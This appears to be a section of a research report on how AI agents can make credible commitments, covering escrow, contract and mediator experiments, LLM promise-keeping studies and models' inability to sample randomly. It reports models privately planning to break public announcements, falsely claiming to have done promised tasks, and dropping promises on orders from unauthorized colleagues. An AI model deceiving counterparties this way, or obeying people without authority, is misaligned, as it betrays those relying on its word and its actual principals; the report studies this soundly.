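Escrow also makes randomized punishment more credible. Suppose a program holds B's deposit of 10 and destroys it with probability 0.25 if B defects. B's expected loss is 2.5, and A can't cancel the punishment by misreporting the draw. Money can be divided, though, so the program could equally well take 2.5 whenever B defects.

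### Experiments with commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement that enforces a promise or penalizes breaking it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds with six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without a device, all the recent models defected almost every time. The average payoff was 7% on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

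Contracts raised the average to 80%. The agents proposed payments that depended on what each player did, voted for one proposal, and played under it if they accepted it. Mediators raised the average to about 70%. A mediator is much like a submitted program in that its full plan is public and it moves on behalf of the players who delegate to it, taking into account who else has delegated. The benefit depended heavily on the model. With mediators available, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85%, while the older GPT-4o scored 24%. In some games GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the better choice but still randomized to "stay unpredictable".

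*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem of delay between making a promise and keeping it. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step, and each starts without the chips for some of the squares. An agent can promise to use its own chips for the other's later steps. When nothing enforced these promises, agents failed to keep 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures happened because the agent had run out of chips, not because it chose to defect.

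The researchers then let the agents agree in advance on a short table of payments, which software carried out. An agent that couldn't make a payment it owed scored zero. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted.

The earlier *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a looser arrangement. Code carried out the agreed penalties, but the GPT-4 agents could still break a contract and pay the penalty. In a pricing version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that broke a contract with a $15 penalty would make $30 and have $15 left after paying, less than the $20 it would earn by complying. Contracts tripled the combined payoff in this game, and raised it by 40% in a game about contributing to a common fund and by 33%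 in one about harvesting apples that grow back faster when more are left. Each figure comes from only five or ten runs.

The agents in the apple game played less well when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long. An agent bound by a program is also bound by any mistakes in it. *FRP-38*, a summary of these experiments by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, reports that GPT-4 agents several times proposed or accepted limits on harvesting that then penalised them.

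In all three studies, the software that ran the game also enforced the agreements. The results are good evidence that language-model agents will use a working device, but they don't show that one is available for a given transaction outside the game. None of the studies tested an ε-grounded program. Newer models still need enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, playing suppliers, broke the contracts they had agreed to in up to 42% of games.

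### Actions that a program cannot take

A program can release a forecast but can't make it accurate. A's agent could upload invented figures, and its program would share them as promised. The program also couldn't stop A from passing B's forecast on to a competitor, or make A's staff put effort into next month's figures.

Other actions depend on facts outside the computer. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), smart contracts can't be used without a reliable digital connection to the sources of those facts. A program that pays for goods on arrival needs someone or something to report that they have arrived. Escrow has the same limitation, because a deposit can be taken for a breach only if someone can establish that the breach occurred. Payment also can't always make up for a loss. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which would be worth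 less to anyone who received it.

Even where the facts are available, the parties have to foresee them. Wyse and colleagues expect their automatic contracts to do less well in volatile settings where agents can't anticipate every outcome. Contracts also need someone with the authority to enforce their terms. Madmon and Tennenholtz observe that payments are practical where a platform already prices and meters its resources, but that decentralized systems often have nobody who could impose payments.

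Supporters of short programs can reply that much of what software agents will want from one another is payment or access to data, computing time, or services, which a program's output can trigger directly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also describes software devices as more promising in the near term than legal contracts or public announcements, because it is unclear how reliably language-model agents respond to legal threats or social norms.

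A program can handle part of many other deals. It can hold the buyer's money until the carrier's records show a delivery, though it can't move the pallets itself. The buyer then has to trust the carrier's records, but not the supplier's promise. The forecasts could work similarly. Each firm would leave a deposit with the host and lose it if its actual deliveries were too far from its forecast. The rule would have to allow for honest errors, so A's agent could still skew its figures within that allowance.

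## How far a commitment stated in natural language binds

A program that takes a deposit when a forecast is too far off needs a number for "too far" set in advance. The two purchasing agents could instead write to each other, "I will send you my honest best estimate every week as long as you do the same." That sentence covers a strike, a discontinued product and many other cases nobody listed. Any language-model agent can read it, and the agents don't have to reveal their code or find a host they both trust. Developers also train their models to be honest, so a model might keep its word simply because it gave it. If models did this reliably, a sentence would bind as firmly as a program and cover more cases.

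Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody enforces it. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often language models act on their own cheap talk when another action would benefit them more.

### Promises that the experimenters assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games. In one game, three to five fishermen share a lake. Each catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per person. The model received the rules, an instruction to maximize its payout, a line stating what it had publicly announced, and the other players' announcements. It then chose its real action in private. The researchers asked the model five times about every distinct combination of announcements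 and took its most frequent answer as its decision.

On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They departed 73% of the time when doing so would have benefited the individual model without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when the benefit would have come at the group's expense.

Each action came up as the announcement about equally often, so a model that ignored its announcement would still contradict it half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six. That averages 66.7%, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate, so GPT-5-mini seems to have ignored its announcements. Other models did respond to theirs, though not always by obeying them. In a game about a common fund, Qwen3-30B always contributed exactly the announced amount, although it got back at most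 half of each token. In a game about a bar that is fun only when fewer than half the players go, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement every time in groups of three and four.

The models also explained their choices, and GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 explanations of broken announcements for awareness of the conflict between announcement and action. About half never mentioned the announcement, and the share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that models pursue the payoff unreflectively more often than they deceive deliberately. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the conflict and left it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did address it in one explanation, writing that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

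None of the models had chosen its announcement. Because the researchers covered every combination, many of the promises were ones no sensible agent would keep. In their worked example, the model has announced a catch of two fish and two others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, the total is ten, one more than the lake can sustain, and everyone gets nothing. The researchers count it as a lie if the model catches one fish instead, even though this saves the lake for all of them.

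Assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities, so the comparison between models is fair. The study is good evidence that a promise on record does little to constrain a model instructed to maximize its payout. It doesn't show how often a model would break a promise it wrote itself. Shi and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. But a model that writes its own promise can choose one it means to keep or one designed to mislead, so the rate could be higher or lower.

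### Promises that the models made themselves

In a second experiment, published in July 2026 as *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. They put five agents at a time through ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose an action after seeing what everyone had announced. It then saw all the actions and rated its trust in each of the others. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the first round and over all ten, when all five ran on the same model.

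| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners split a bill equally | 90 / 97 | 100 / 27 | 96 / 98 |
| A bar is fun if fewer than half go | 46 / 49 | 39 / 37 | 100 / 99 |
| Fishermen share a lake | 86 / 74 | 95 / 54 | 31 / 10 |
| One volunteer must bear a cost | 10 / 29 | 60 / 62 | 98 / 66 |
| Players contribute to a common fund | 97 / 26 | 100 / 20 | 89 / 88 |
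| The lowest effort sets the reward | 57 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 72 / 25 |

Claude had the 0% rate of broken announcements and Llama the 98.6% rate, although Shi and colleagues write that both came from the same model. In the opening round, however, Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and all of them in two others. That round is the closest to a one-off deal, since the agents had no history with each other and their instructions mentioned no later rounds. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and game, agents broke 70% of their announcements in the opening round and 49% over all ten rounds.

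Claude's perfect record is the best result for communication in either study. In that game, each agent receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. If everyone announces the maximum effort of 5, an agent that then does less lowers its own payoff. The Claude agents all earned 5 in every round, the highest payoff possible, while the GPT-5.2 agents, which could also talk, averaged 0.62. Cheap talk can therefore be valuable where nobody gains by going back on it, but in the prisoner's dilemma an agent does gain by going back on a promise to cooperate.

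The private plans predicted the agents' actions far better than the public announcements did. GPT-5.2 ordered what it had planned in 99.9% of rounds of the diners' game and what it had announced in 3.3%. In the combinations with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned over 90% of the breaches. There were exceptions, notably GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. The plan is also text that the model generated, and the agent saw it again when making its final choice, so it may have influenced the action as well as predicted it. The instructions also encouraged double-dealing to some extent by telling agents to maximize their outcome and stressing that the final choice was private.

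Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the other agents. In the diners' game, an expensive dish gives 10 in enjoyment and adds 8 to the shared bill, while a cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. Each of the five diners gets 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. The Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they broke nearly every announcement but still earned 2.99 on average. The GPT-5.2 agents broke about as many announcements, but they did so by ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2.

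Groups that mixed models had a further problem because the models treated announcements differently. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. Claude and GPT-5.2 made that announcement and then ordered the expensive dish. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62. It did slightly worse when it announced last and could see everyone else's statements. But two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents came out well ahead. In most of the other games, the gaps were smaller.

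An agent can be honest and still not cooperate, since it may truthfully announce that it will defect. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other, both usually announced the cheap dish in the opening round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they had learned to announce the expensive dish truthfully. Their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but each still earned a payoff of only 2.

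Neither study told the models that an announcement was binding, and Shi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether saying so would help. Agents were more reliable in the board game described earlier, where they kept most of their promises to hand over coloured chips. The evidence so far suggests that how reliably agents keep promises depends on the combination of model, game and instructions, so results from one setting are a poor guide to behaviour in another.

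### Promises without the means, and promises that others cancel

An agent can also break a promise when it gains nothing by doing so. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent has no way to keep. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" will not run tomorrow unless the user writes to it again or a tool starts it. The researchers gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, tested without tools, failed in 45.9% of their replies. In most of these failures, the model promised something it could not do, and in the rest it claimed to have done it already. The rate was still at least 31.5% after discounting every case that the automatic checker had probably flagged by mistake.

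GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of replies, though it also judged its own answers. It usually replied that it couldn't do what the user wanted. Stating the limits in the prompt cut the smaller models' failures to 25%. When the models did have a scheduling tool, explaining how it worked made no difference to the failure rate. The smaller models never called the tool for about 8% of the promises that needed it.

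An empty promise, unlike a broken one, can be detected at once from the agent's tools and the conditions under which it runs. A counterparty could therefore ask for a list of the agent's tools before relying on its word. However, Tang and colleagues checked only that an agent called a suitable tool, not that it entered the right details, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, asked what happens when someone tries to cancel a promise. In a scripted company chat, an employee, Alice, asks an assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later Alice, a colleague, her manager or a bot says the room is no longer needed. Under the researchers' rule, only Alice, or someone authorized by her or by company policy, can release the assistant from its promise.

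Smaller models tended to lose track of real cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B acted anyway in 69% of runs after the person it had made the promise to cancelled, often having acknowledged the cancellation a few messages earlier. Larger models remembered cancellations but also accepted them from people with no authority to cancel. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague without authority told them to. The colleague's instruction does not account for all of these failures, since the two models also failed to act in 31% and 17% of runs in which nobody cancelled. When the person who had received the promise cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models followed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs.

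A written policy on who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's share of fully correct runs from 50% to 81%. GPT-6 Luna's share was 49% with the policy alone and 83% when it also kept a ledger of its promises. Keeping a ledger without the policy was risky because the models often recorded unauthorized cancellations as valid and then acted on them.

Alice can release the assistant from its promise because she benefits from it. The same rule doesn't work for threats, because the target would always choose to cancel. A threat therefore has to specify that someone other than the target can cancel it, or that no one can. Otherwise the target might get a compliant agent to drop the threat by sending a message claiming that the agent's owner has changed her mind.

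### "I will retaliate with probability 10%"

All the promises in these experiments named a definite action, so one observation was enough to show whether the agent had kept its word. One observation can't show whether an agent has kept a promise to act with a given probability. Suppose that A's agent tells B's, "If you cross me, I will retaliate with probability 10%", and that B thinks A is equally likely to mean this or to be bluffing and never retaliate. B defies A once and nothing happens. An honest A would do nothing 90% of the time and a bluffer always would, so B should raise its estimate of the chance of a bluff from 50% to about 53%.

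By the one-in-twenty standard used earlier, B would have to defy A 29 times without retaliation before it could conclude that A was bluffing. If A does retaliate, B knows that the threat wasn't empty, but the true probability could be 10%, 50% or 100%. Telling 10% from 5%, with a one-in-twenty risk of error either way, would take roughly 290 acts of defiance, more than most business relationships would survive.

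The sentence is also ambiguous. "Cross me" could refer to a withheld, late or careless forecast, and A would decide which of these count. The number of draws matters even more. If B withholds five forecasts during a contract, a single draw for the whole contract gives a 10% chance of retaliation, while a draw for each breach gives a 41% chance of at least one. If A instead draws every day for a month after a single breach, the chance is 96%. A could claim to be following its stated policy in all three cases.

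The sentence may not even be a commitment. "With probability 10%" might be A's forecast of what it will decide when the time comes. That forecast could be accurate if A retaliated only on the one occasion in ten when it had little to lose by doing so, but B could then safely defy A whenever A had a lot to lose by retaliating. A commitment to randomize requires a draw that doesn't depend on the circumstances.

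The agent also needs a source of randomness. If it has no random-number tool, its commitment is empty unless the model's own sampling can produce the stated frequency. Even with a source of randomness, an agent that doesn't run again after the conversation ends couldn't carry out the retaliation.

### A precise version

Suppose that the two firms exchange forecasts every week through a host, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used throughout. A's agent could replace its sentence with this rule:

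> This rule covers weeks 1 to 26. If the host's log shows no complete forecast from firm B by 17:00 UTC on Friday, the host draws a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, and publishes it. If the number is 10 or less, firm A's agent sends firm B no forecasts for the next 13 weeks, even if those weeks run past week 26. If the number is higher, firm A's agent shares as before and does nothing else about that week's breach. A forecast is complete if it has a figure for each of the 25 agreed products. The host makes no draw during a suspension, or in a week when its log records an outage. Only a notice that both firms sign before the Friday deadline can cancel the rule.

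The original sentence supplied a speaker, a target, a vague action and a number. The formal definition of a commitment that Tang and colleagues use also has places for the condition, the time window and the terms of release. It has none for chance, so a randomized commitment needs more than the standard definition provides. The rewriting had to add:

1. A trigger that both sides can observe. The host's log settles whether B sent a complete forecast, so A no longer judges its own case.

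2. The size of the punishment. A week in which both firms share is worth 3 to each, and a week in which neither does is worth 1, so a 13-week suspension costs B 26. A 10% chance of this is an expected loss of 2.6, which exceeds the 2 that B gains by withholding once. A suspension of ten weeks or fewer would not deter B.

3. The number of draws. There is one for each week in which B fails to deliver, and A can't repeat a draw whose result it dislikes.

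4. A source of chance. The host supplies the number, so A's agent doesn't need a sampler of its own. The draw also can't depend on how costly a suspension would be to A that week.

5. What happens if the draw spares B. Without this clause, A could respond to every breach with some milder reprisal, and B's expected loss would be higher than the rule implies.

6. A start, an end and an exception for failures that aren't B's fault.

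7. Who can cancel. B can't do it alone, and neither can A. If A could, B would have reason to expect a cancellation before every draw, because a suspension costs A 26 as well.

8. Publication of the number. This allows B to check A's conduct from a single case. If the host publishes a 7 and A goes on sharing, A has broken its word.

The last addition replaces one probabilistic promise with a series of definite ones, each conditional on a published number. B no longer needs hundreds of observations to test A's reliability, though only about one breach in ten will produce a number that requires A to do something it would rather avoid. B also has to trust that the host drew the numbers honestly.

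Most of the rule could now be written as a short program, but it has lost much of the advantage of ordinary language. B could satisfy it with 25 invented figures, a case the original sentence, though vague, would have covered. A could change the trigger to "a forecast made in good faith" and name a third party or another model as the judge. This is risky too, because in the board-game experiment both agents reached their goals less often with ordinary-language contracts interpreted by a model than with no contract.

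Stating the rule precisely also doesn't give A a new reason to follow it. A suspension harms A too, so without a host or a deposit to enforce the rule, A would still be tempted to leave B unpunished.

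## Can a model's own sampling deliver the stated probability?

In the precise version of A's threat, a host draws the random number. It would be simpler for A's model to do this itself. Language models already pick each token at random, so a model might be able to follow the instruction "cooperate outright 5% of the time" without outside help. The model would have to give each answer the right logit, and the software would have to turn the logits into tokens without distorting the odds.

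### How decoding settings change ε

Suppose a model's logit for SIMULATE is exactly 2.94 higher than its logit for COOPERATE, as calculated earlier. COOPERATE then has a probability of 5% only at temperature 1, and developers often recommend a different temperature. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the recommended temperature of 0.6, where the same gap gives COOPERATE a probability of only 0.7%.

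The recommended settings also included a top-p of 0.95. The software adds up the token probabilities, starting with the most likely token, and discards the remaining tokens once the total reaches the top-p value. At temperature 0.6, SIMULATE alone has a probability of 99.3%, so the software discards COOPERATE before it draws a token.

| Temperature | Top-p | Chance of COOPERATE | Average runs per chain |
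|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | never ends |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 | never ends |
| 0.6 | 1 (off) | 0.7% | 136 |
| 1 | 1 (off) | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.95 or 1 | 19% | 5.4 |

At temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95, SIMULATE has exactly 95%, and a rounding error could decide whether COOPERATE survives.

At a temperature of zero, every identical nested call makes the same choice, so the endless regress returns. A positive temperature doesn't help if the software reuses one seed for every nested call.

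An owner who knows the temperature could correct for it. At 0.6, a logit gap of 1.77 would restore the 5% probability. But this requires fine control over the logits, which models rarely had in the experiments below.

### Reading the probability of a reasoning model

For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of cooperating outright is, as noted earlier, a sum over every piece of reasoning *r* that it might have written:

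P(COOPERATE) = Σᵣ P(*r*) × P(COOPERATE | *r*).

The logits at the final word give the probability of that word only for the reasoning the model happened to write this time. Suppose that one piece of reasoning in twenty ends with a decision to cooperate, the rest end with a decision not to, and the model sticks to its reasoning 99.9% of the time. The true probability of cooperating is about 5.1%, but an observer would see 99.9% in some runs and 0.1% in the others. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out this distortion in *Flipping Against All Odds*, and Gu and colleagues switched reasoning off when they examined logits.

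The written reasoning isn't a dependable guide either. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a random digit and reproduced a summary of its reasoning. The summary describes calling an internal random-number generator, which the model doesn't have, and getting a 3. The model then answered 8. The summary may have left something out, but an outsider would usually have no better evidence.

The remaining method is to run the whole agent many times and count the outcomes. Measuring a rate near 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,900 runs, as it did for A's ten-line program, but in each run a model now has to write out its reasoning.

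### What models do when told to randomize

In the simplest experiment, researchers ask a model for one random outcome many times, each time with an empty context. These calls resemble a chain of nested simulations in which each run has to make its own draw.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to sample from 15 probability distributions, making 1,000 calls for each combination. Ten of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed a statistical test on every distribution. Llama 4 Scout passed on one, a coin with 70/30 odds. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 outcomes in a single reply, because they could balance new outcomes against earlier ones. Even then, the median model passed on only 7% of the distributions.

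With so many samples, a test also fails models for errors too small to undermine a commitment. Nobody would be much worse off if a stated ε of 0.05 were really 0.07. The size of the error matters more than whether a model passes, and for the 70/30 coin the error was large. Six of the 11 models were 0.31 or 0.32 away from the correct distribution, about as far as a model that never gave the 30% outcome would be.

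*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GPT-4o, by now an old model, on a choice between two outcomes with stated probabilities of 70% and 30%. It gave the 70% outcome in all 200 calls. Swapping the percentages made it switch to the other outcome, so its choice clearly depended on the numbers. It also gave the right probabilities when asked to describe the distribution.

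The gap between the model's top two logits ranged from 3.75 to over 16 across tasks. If SIMULATE's logit were 14 higher than COOPERATE's, the model would choose COOPERATE about once in 1.2 million calls at temperature 1 and about once in 1,100 at temperature 2, the highest the provider allowed. Raising the probability of COOPERATE to 5% would take a temperature of 4.8.

Gu and colleagues examined what an opponent could gain from such a bias. They told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one on each request, choosing each with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit it. They made 1,024 separate calls and calculated how often an attacker would succeed by always targeting the server that the model inspected least. An attacker succeeds 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard, and no guard can do better. The attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time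 against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%.

A more forgiving test also produced low scores. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 tasks and collected 100 answers to each. A model failed a task only if honest sampling would produce a match that poor less than once in 10,000 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did best, passing 32.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. Some tasks describe a random process through code or a story, so a model may have failed because it misunderstood the process. But Claude passed 98% of the tasks when the test used only two of its answers to each. Its individual answers were plausible, and their lack of variety showed only in larger samples.

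The researchers had switched reasoning off for these results. When they switched it on for four of the models, scores on the code and text tasks rose by 0 to 3.5 percentage points.

Newer models have the same problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably without a random-number tool. Foster called the three commercial models 120 times at each probability. That is enough to show that a model never picks a 10% option, but not that it never picks a 1% option, because correct sampling would also miss the 1% option in all 120 calls about 30% of the time. Foster didn't test these companies' largest models, although larger models haven't done much better in the other studies.

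Another of Foster's results shows that an average can hide a complete lack of randomness. In a game where the best strategy is to choose each of two options half the time, Google's Gemma 4 picked the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Each option came first in half of Foster's prompts, so the overall split was exactly even. These prompts didn't ask for a random choice, but a commitment could fail in the same way. If a model always cooperated outright under 5% of prompts and never under the others, an auditor who averaged over prompts would report an ε of 5%. But the prompt hardly changes from one run to the next within a chain of simulations, so two copies of this model would keep simulating each other without end under 95% of prompts.

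### Where the bias comes from

Much of the bias in a model's sampling arises in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit with reasoning switched off and examined the logits. OLMo 3 7B Think, a post-trained model, put 69% of the probability on a single digit. Its base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%, much closer to the correct 10%.

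Jang and colleagues measured the earlier OLMo 2 at several stages of its training. Its average distance from the target distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of three post-training stages, reaching 0.44. They also compared two models derived from the base model Qwen2.5. The one trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, sampled about as well as the base model, while the one trained to follow instructions had more than twice the base model's error. Post-training likely has this effect because it rewards the best answer to a prompt, and a random draw has none.

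The base models weren't reliable either, and they are poor at following the instructions an agent needs to follow. But the comparison suggests that the bias comes from how developers currently train assistants and isn't inherent in language models. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) and *Sample What You Say* (2026) both try to correct the bias through training. Gu and colleagues doubt whether developers could add such training to a general-purpose model without weakening the randomness or the model's other abilities.

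### Attempts to correct it without retraining

Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2, and separately varied top-p and top-k. No setting brought the samples close enough to the target to pass a test. Higher temperatures helped a little, so they tried going up to 10, but the models then often failed to answer in the required format. In Abaskohi and colleagues' benchmark, Nemotron 3 Super passed about 40% of the code and text tasks at temperature 1.2 and 5% at 0.1. Raising the temperature therefore improves some models' sampling but does not fix it.

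A prompt's wording also affects how closely a model matches the stated probability, and its language can too. Xiao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to flip coins with 101 different stated probabilities. Its flips were off by 25 percentage points on average when the prompt gave the probability of only one outcome, and by as little as 12 when it gave both. The best wording varied from model to model. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models flipped coins almost evenly in one language but collapsed to one side in another.

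A model can also try to correct itself if it sees its past draws. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a record of its earlier digits, it chose all ten about equally often but tended to avoid digits it had chosen recently. This behavior would seriously weaken a threat, because A's agent would be least likely to punish just after it had punished, and B could choose that moment to defy A. Foster found that a record of past choices alone didn't make models reliable.

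*String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random-looking string and then calculate its choice from the characters. It reports near-ideal results with capable models, but the strings aren't very random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), Guo, Lv and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters, and that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters.

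One proposed method has the model write two strings and compare them one character at a time. If the character in the first string comes later in the computer's standard ordering, the model writes a 1, and otherwise a 0. A preference for certain characters affects both strings equally, so it should largely cancel out. The resulting bits form a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how far two models' numbers strayed from an even spread, measured by the largest gap between the actual and uniform cumulative distributions.

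| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number directly | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Calculate it from one string | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Calculate it from two strings | 0.14 | 0.08 |

A generator that sampled at the stated probabilities would usually score below 0.10 with samples of this size. The comparison puts the one-string method at a slight disadvantage, because it was designed for choosing between a few options.

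The gap also limits how wrong ε can be. If an agent cooperates outright whenever its number is below 0.05, the true probability can differ from 5% by at most the gap. With two strings, Claude's ε would therefore lie between 0 and 19%, which is safely below 1/3 but may be close to zero. Because ties count as 0, small numbers come up slightly too often, which pushes ε away from zero. If 5% of the comparisons are ties and the two strings are independent, a branch that requires five zeros in a row occurs 4.0% of the time instead of 3.1%.

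Guo and colleagues warn that an adversary who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings, and they warn against using the method where money is directly at stake. That rules out many dealings in which agents would want commitments.

### How much bias each commitment can tolerate

An ε-grounded commitment can tolerate large errors in ε as long as ε stays between zero and its upper limit, which is 1/3 with the payoffs used here. But models tend to leave out the less likely option, which pushes ε towards zero. Suppose two agents each used "inspect server D" from the patrol experiment as the signal for a 25% grounding branch, and both had Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias. Their chains would average 1,000 runs instead of 4. If a host stopped any chain that hadn't ended after 90 runs and treated it as a defection, about 91% of chains would fail.

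If the agents had used server C, the same bias would have caused the opposite problem. Each agent would have cooperated outright 70% of the time, so an opponent that always defected would have earned 3.8, compared with 3 for cooperating.

If only one side's branch shrinks from 25% to 0.1%, the average chain grows from 4 runs to about 8, because the other side still ends it regularly. But the two sides may well use the same model, and Foster notes that users of one model may inherit the same strategic biases, so both branches could nearly disappear.

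Randomized punishment has much less room for error, because it fails if the true probability falls below the level needed to deter. In the precise version of A's threat, B loses 26 if suspended and gains 2 by withholding a forecast, so the true probability of suspension has to exceed 7.7%. The stated probability is 10%, so a shortfall of three percentage points would make the threat useless, while an error of that size would make almost no difference to a grounding branch.

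| Commitment | Stated | Delivered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding branch, both sides | 25% | 0.1% | 1,000 runs per chain instead of 4 |
| Grounding branch, one side only | 25% | 0.1% | About 8 runs instead of 4 |
| Grounding branch | 25% | 70% | A constant defector earns 3.8 instead of 2 |
| Suspension costing 26, to deter a gain of 2 | 10% | 5% | B expects to lose 1.3 and defies |
| Suspension costing 26, to deter a gain of 2 | 60% | 100% | B loses 26 for every breach |

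A could allow for error by announcing a higher probability, but this doesn't work well with a model that always chooses the likelier option. Such a model would never carry out a threat of 10% or 40%, and would always carry out one of 60%. The other side would face either no punishment or the full one, whereas randomizing was meant to allow something in between.

### Supplying the random number

Models are far better at using a random number than at producing one. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked them to turn it into a choice. Given 0.639 and seven colours, for example, Qwen3-32B divided the interval into seven equal parts and picked the fifth colour, purple. This arithmetic has one right answer. For a choice between ten digits, the Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters all passed the test, and the two smaller ones failed. Models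 also handled unequal probabilities, though they may fail on more complicated conversions. An ε-grounded commitment needs only a comparison, such as whether 0.62 is below 0.05.

The number has to determine the choice completely. Xiao and colleagues tried a method that supplies only part of the randomness. The prompt gives the model the result of a fair coin flip, and the model either accepts it or asks for another, with acceptance probabilities that should produce the desired bias. This reduced Llama 3.1's average error from about 20 percentage points to 6. To take a 5% grounding branch, however, the model would have to accept every 0 but only 5.3% of the 1s. It would still have to make that rare random choice by itself, and if it never accepted a 1, it would never take the branch.

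An agent's owner can give the model a tool that generates random numbers instead of putting one in the prompt. In Foster's experiment, such a tool brought the models' choices close to the stated probabilities. Most of the models were still exploitable in the game, where they had to work out the right probabilities themselves, but this matters less for a commitment whose probability the two sides have already fixed. However, the tool allowed up to four draws per decision, and the model chose how to use them. An agent that preferred not to punish could keep drawing until it got a number that spared the other side, which would reduce a 25% chance of punishment to 0.4%.

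Using code to generate random numbers can also fail. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python programs, and the models called Python's random-number function, but separate calls kept returning the same result. The researchers suspect that the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the code, started from the same fixed seed each time.

In a chain of simulations, this would be as bad as a temperature of zero. With ε at 0.05, the repeated number has a 95% chance of being above the threshold, and then no run takes the grounding branch. If the number is below the threshold, the agent cooperates with everyone, including constant defectors.

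Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped. Gemini 3 Pro followed this instruction well, while Gemini 2.5 models sometimes ignored it. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce related numbers, which matters because a chain of simulations may make many calls in quick succession. Asking a model to choose its own seed did not solve the problem, because it favoured certain seeds. Gu and colleagues suggest a sampler outside the model that keeps its state between calls, so each request gets the next number in a sequence.

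The most dependable arrangement is the one in the earlier step-by-step example, where ordinary code compares the number with ε before the model writes anything. The model then only has to follow definite instructions, and even GPT-4o did that perfectly when Jang and colleagues told it always to output 5. The code has to give every nested run a fresh number, and the other side needs proof that the number was fair.

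## Can the other side check that a draw was honest?

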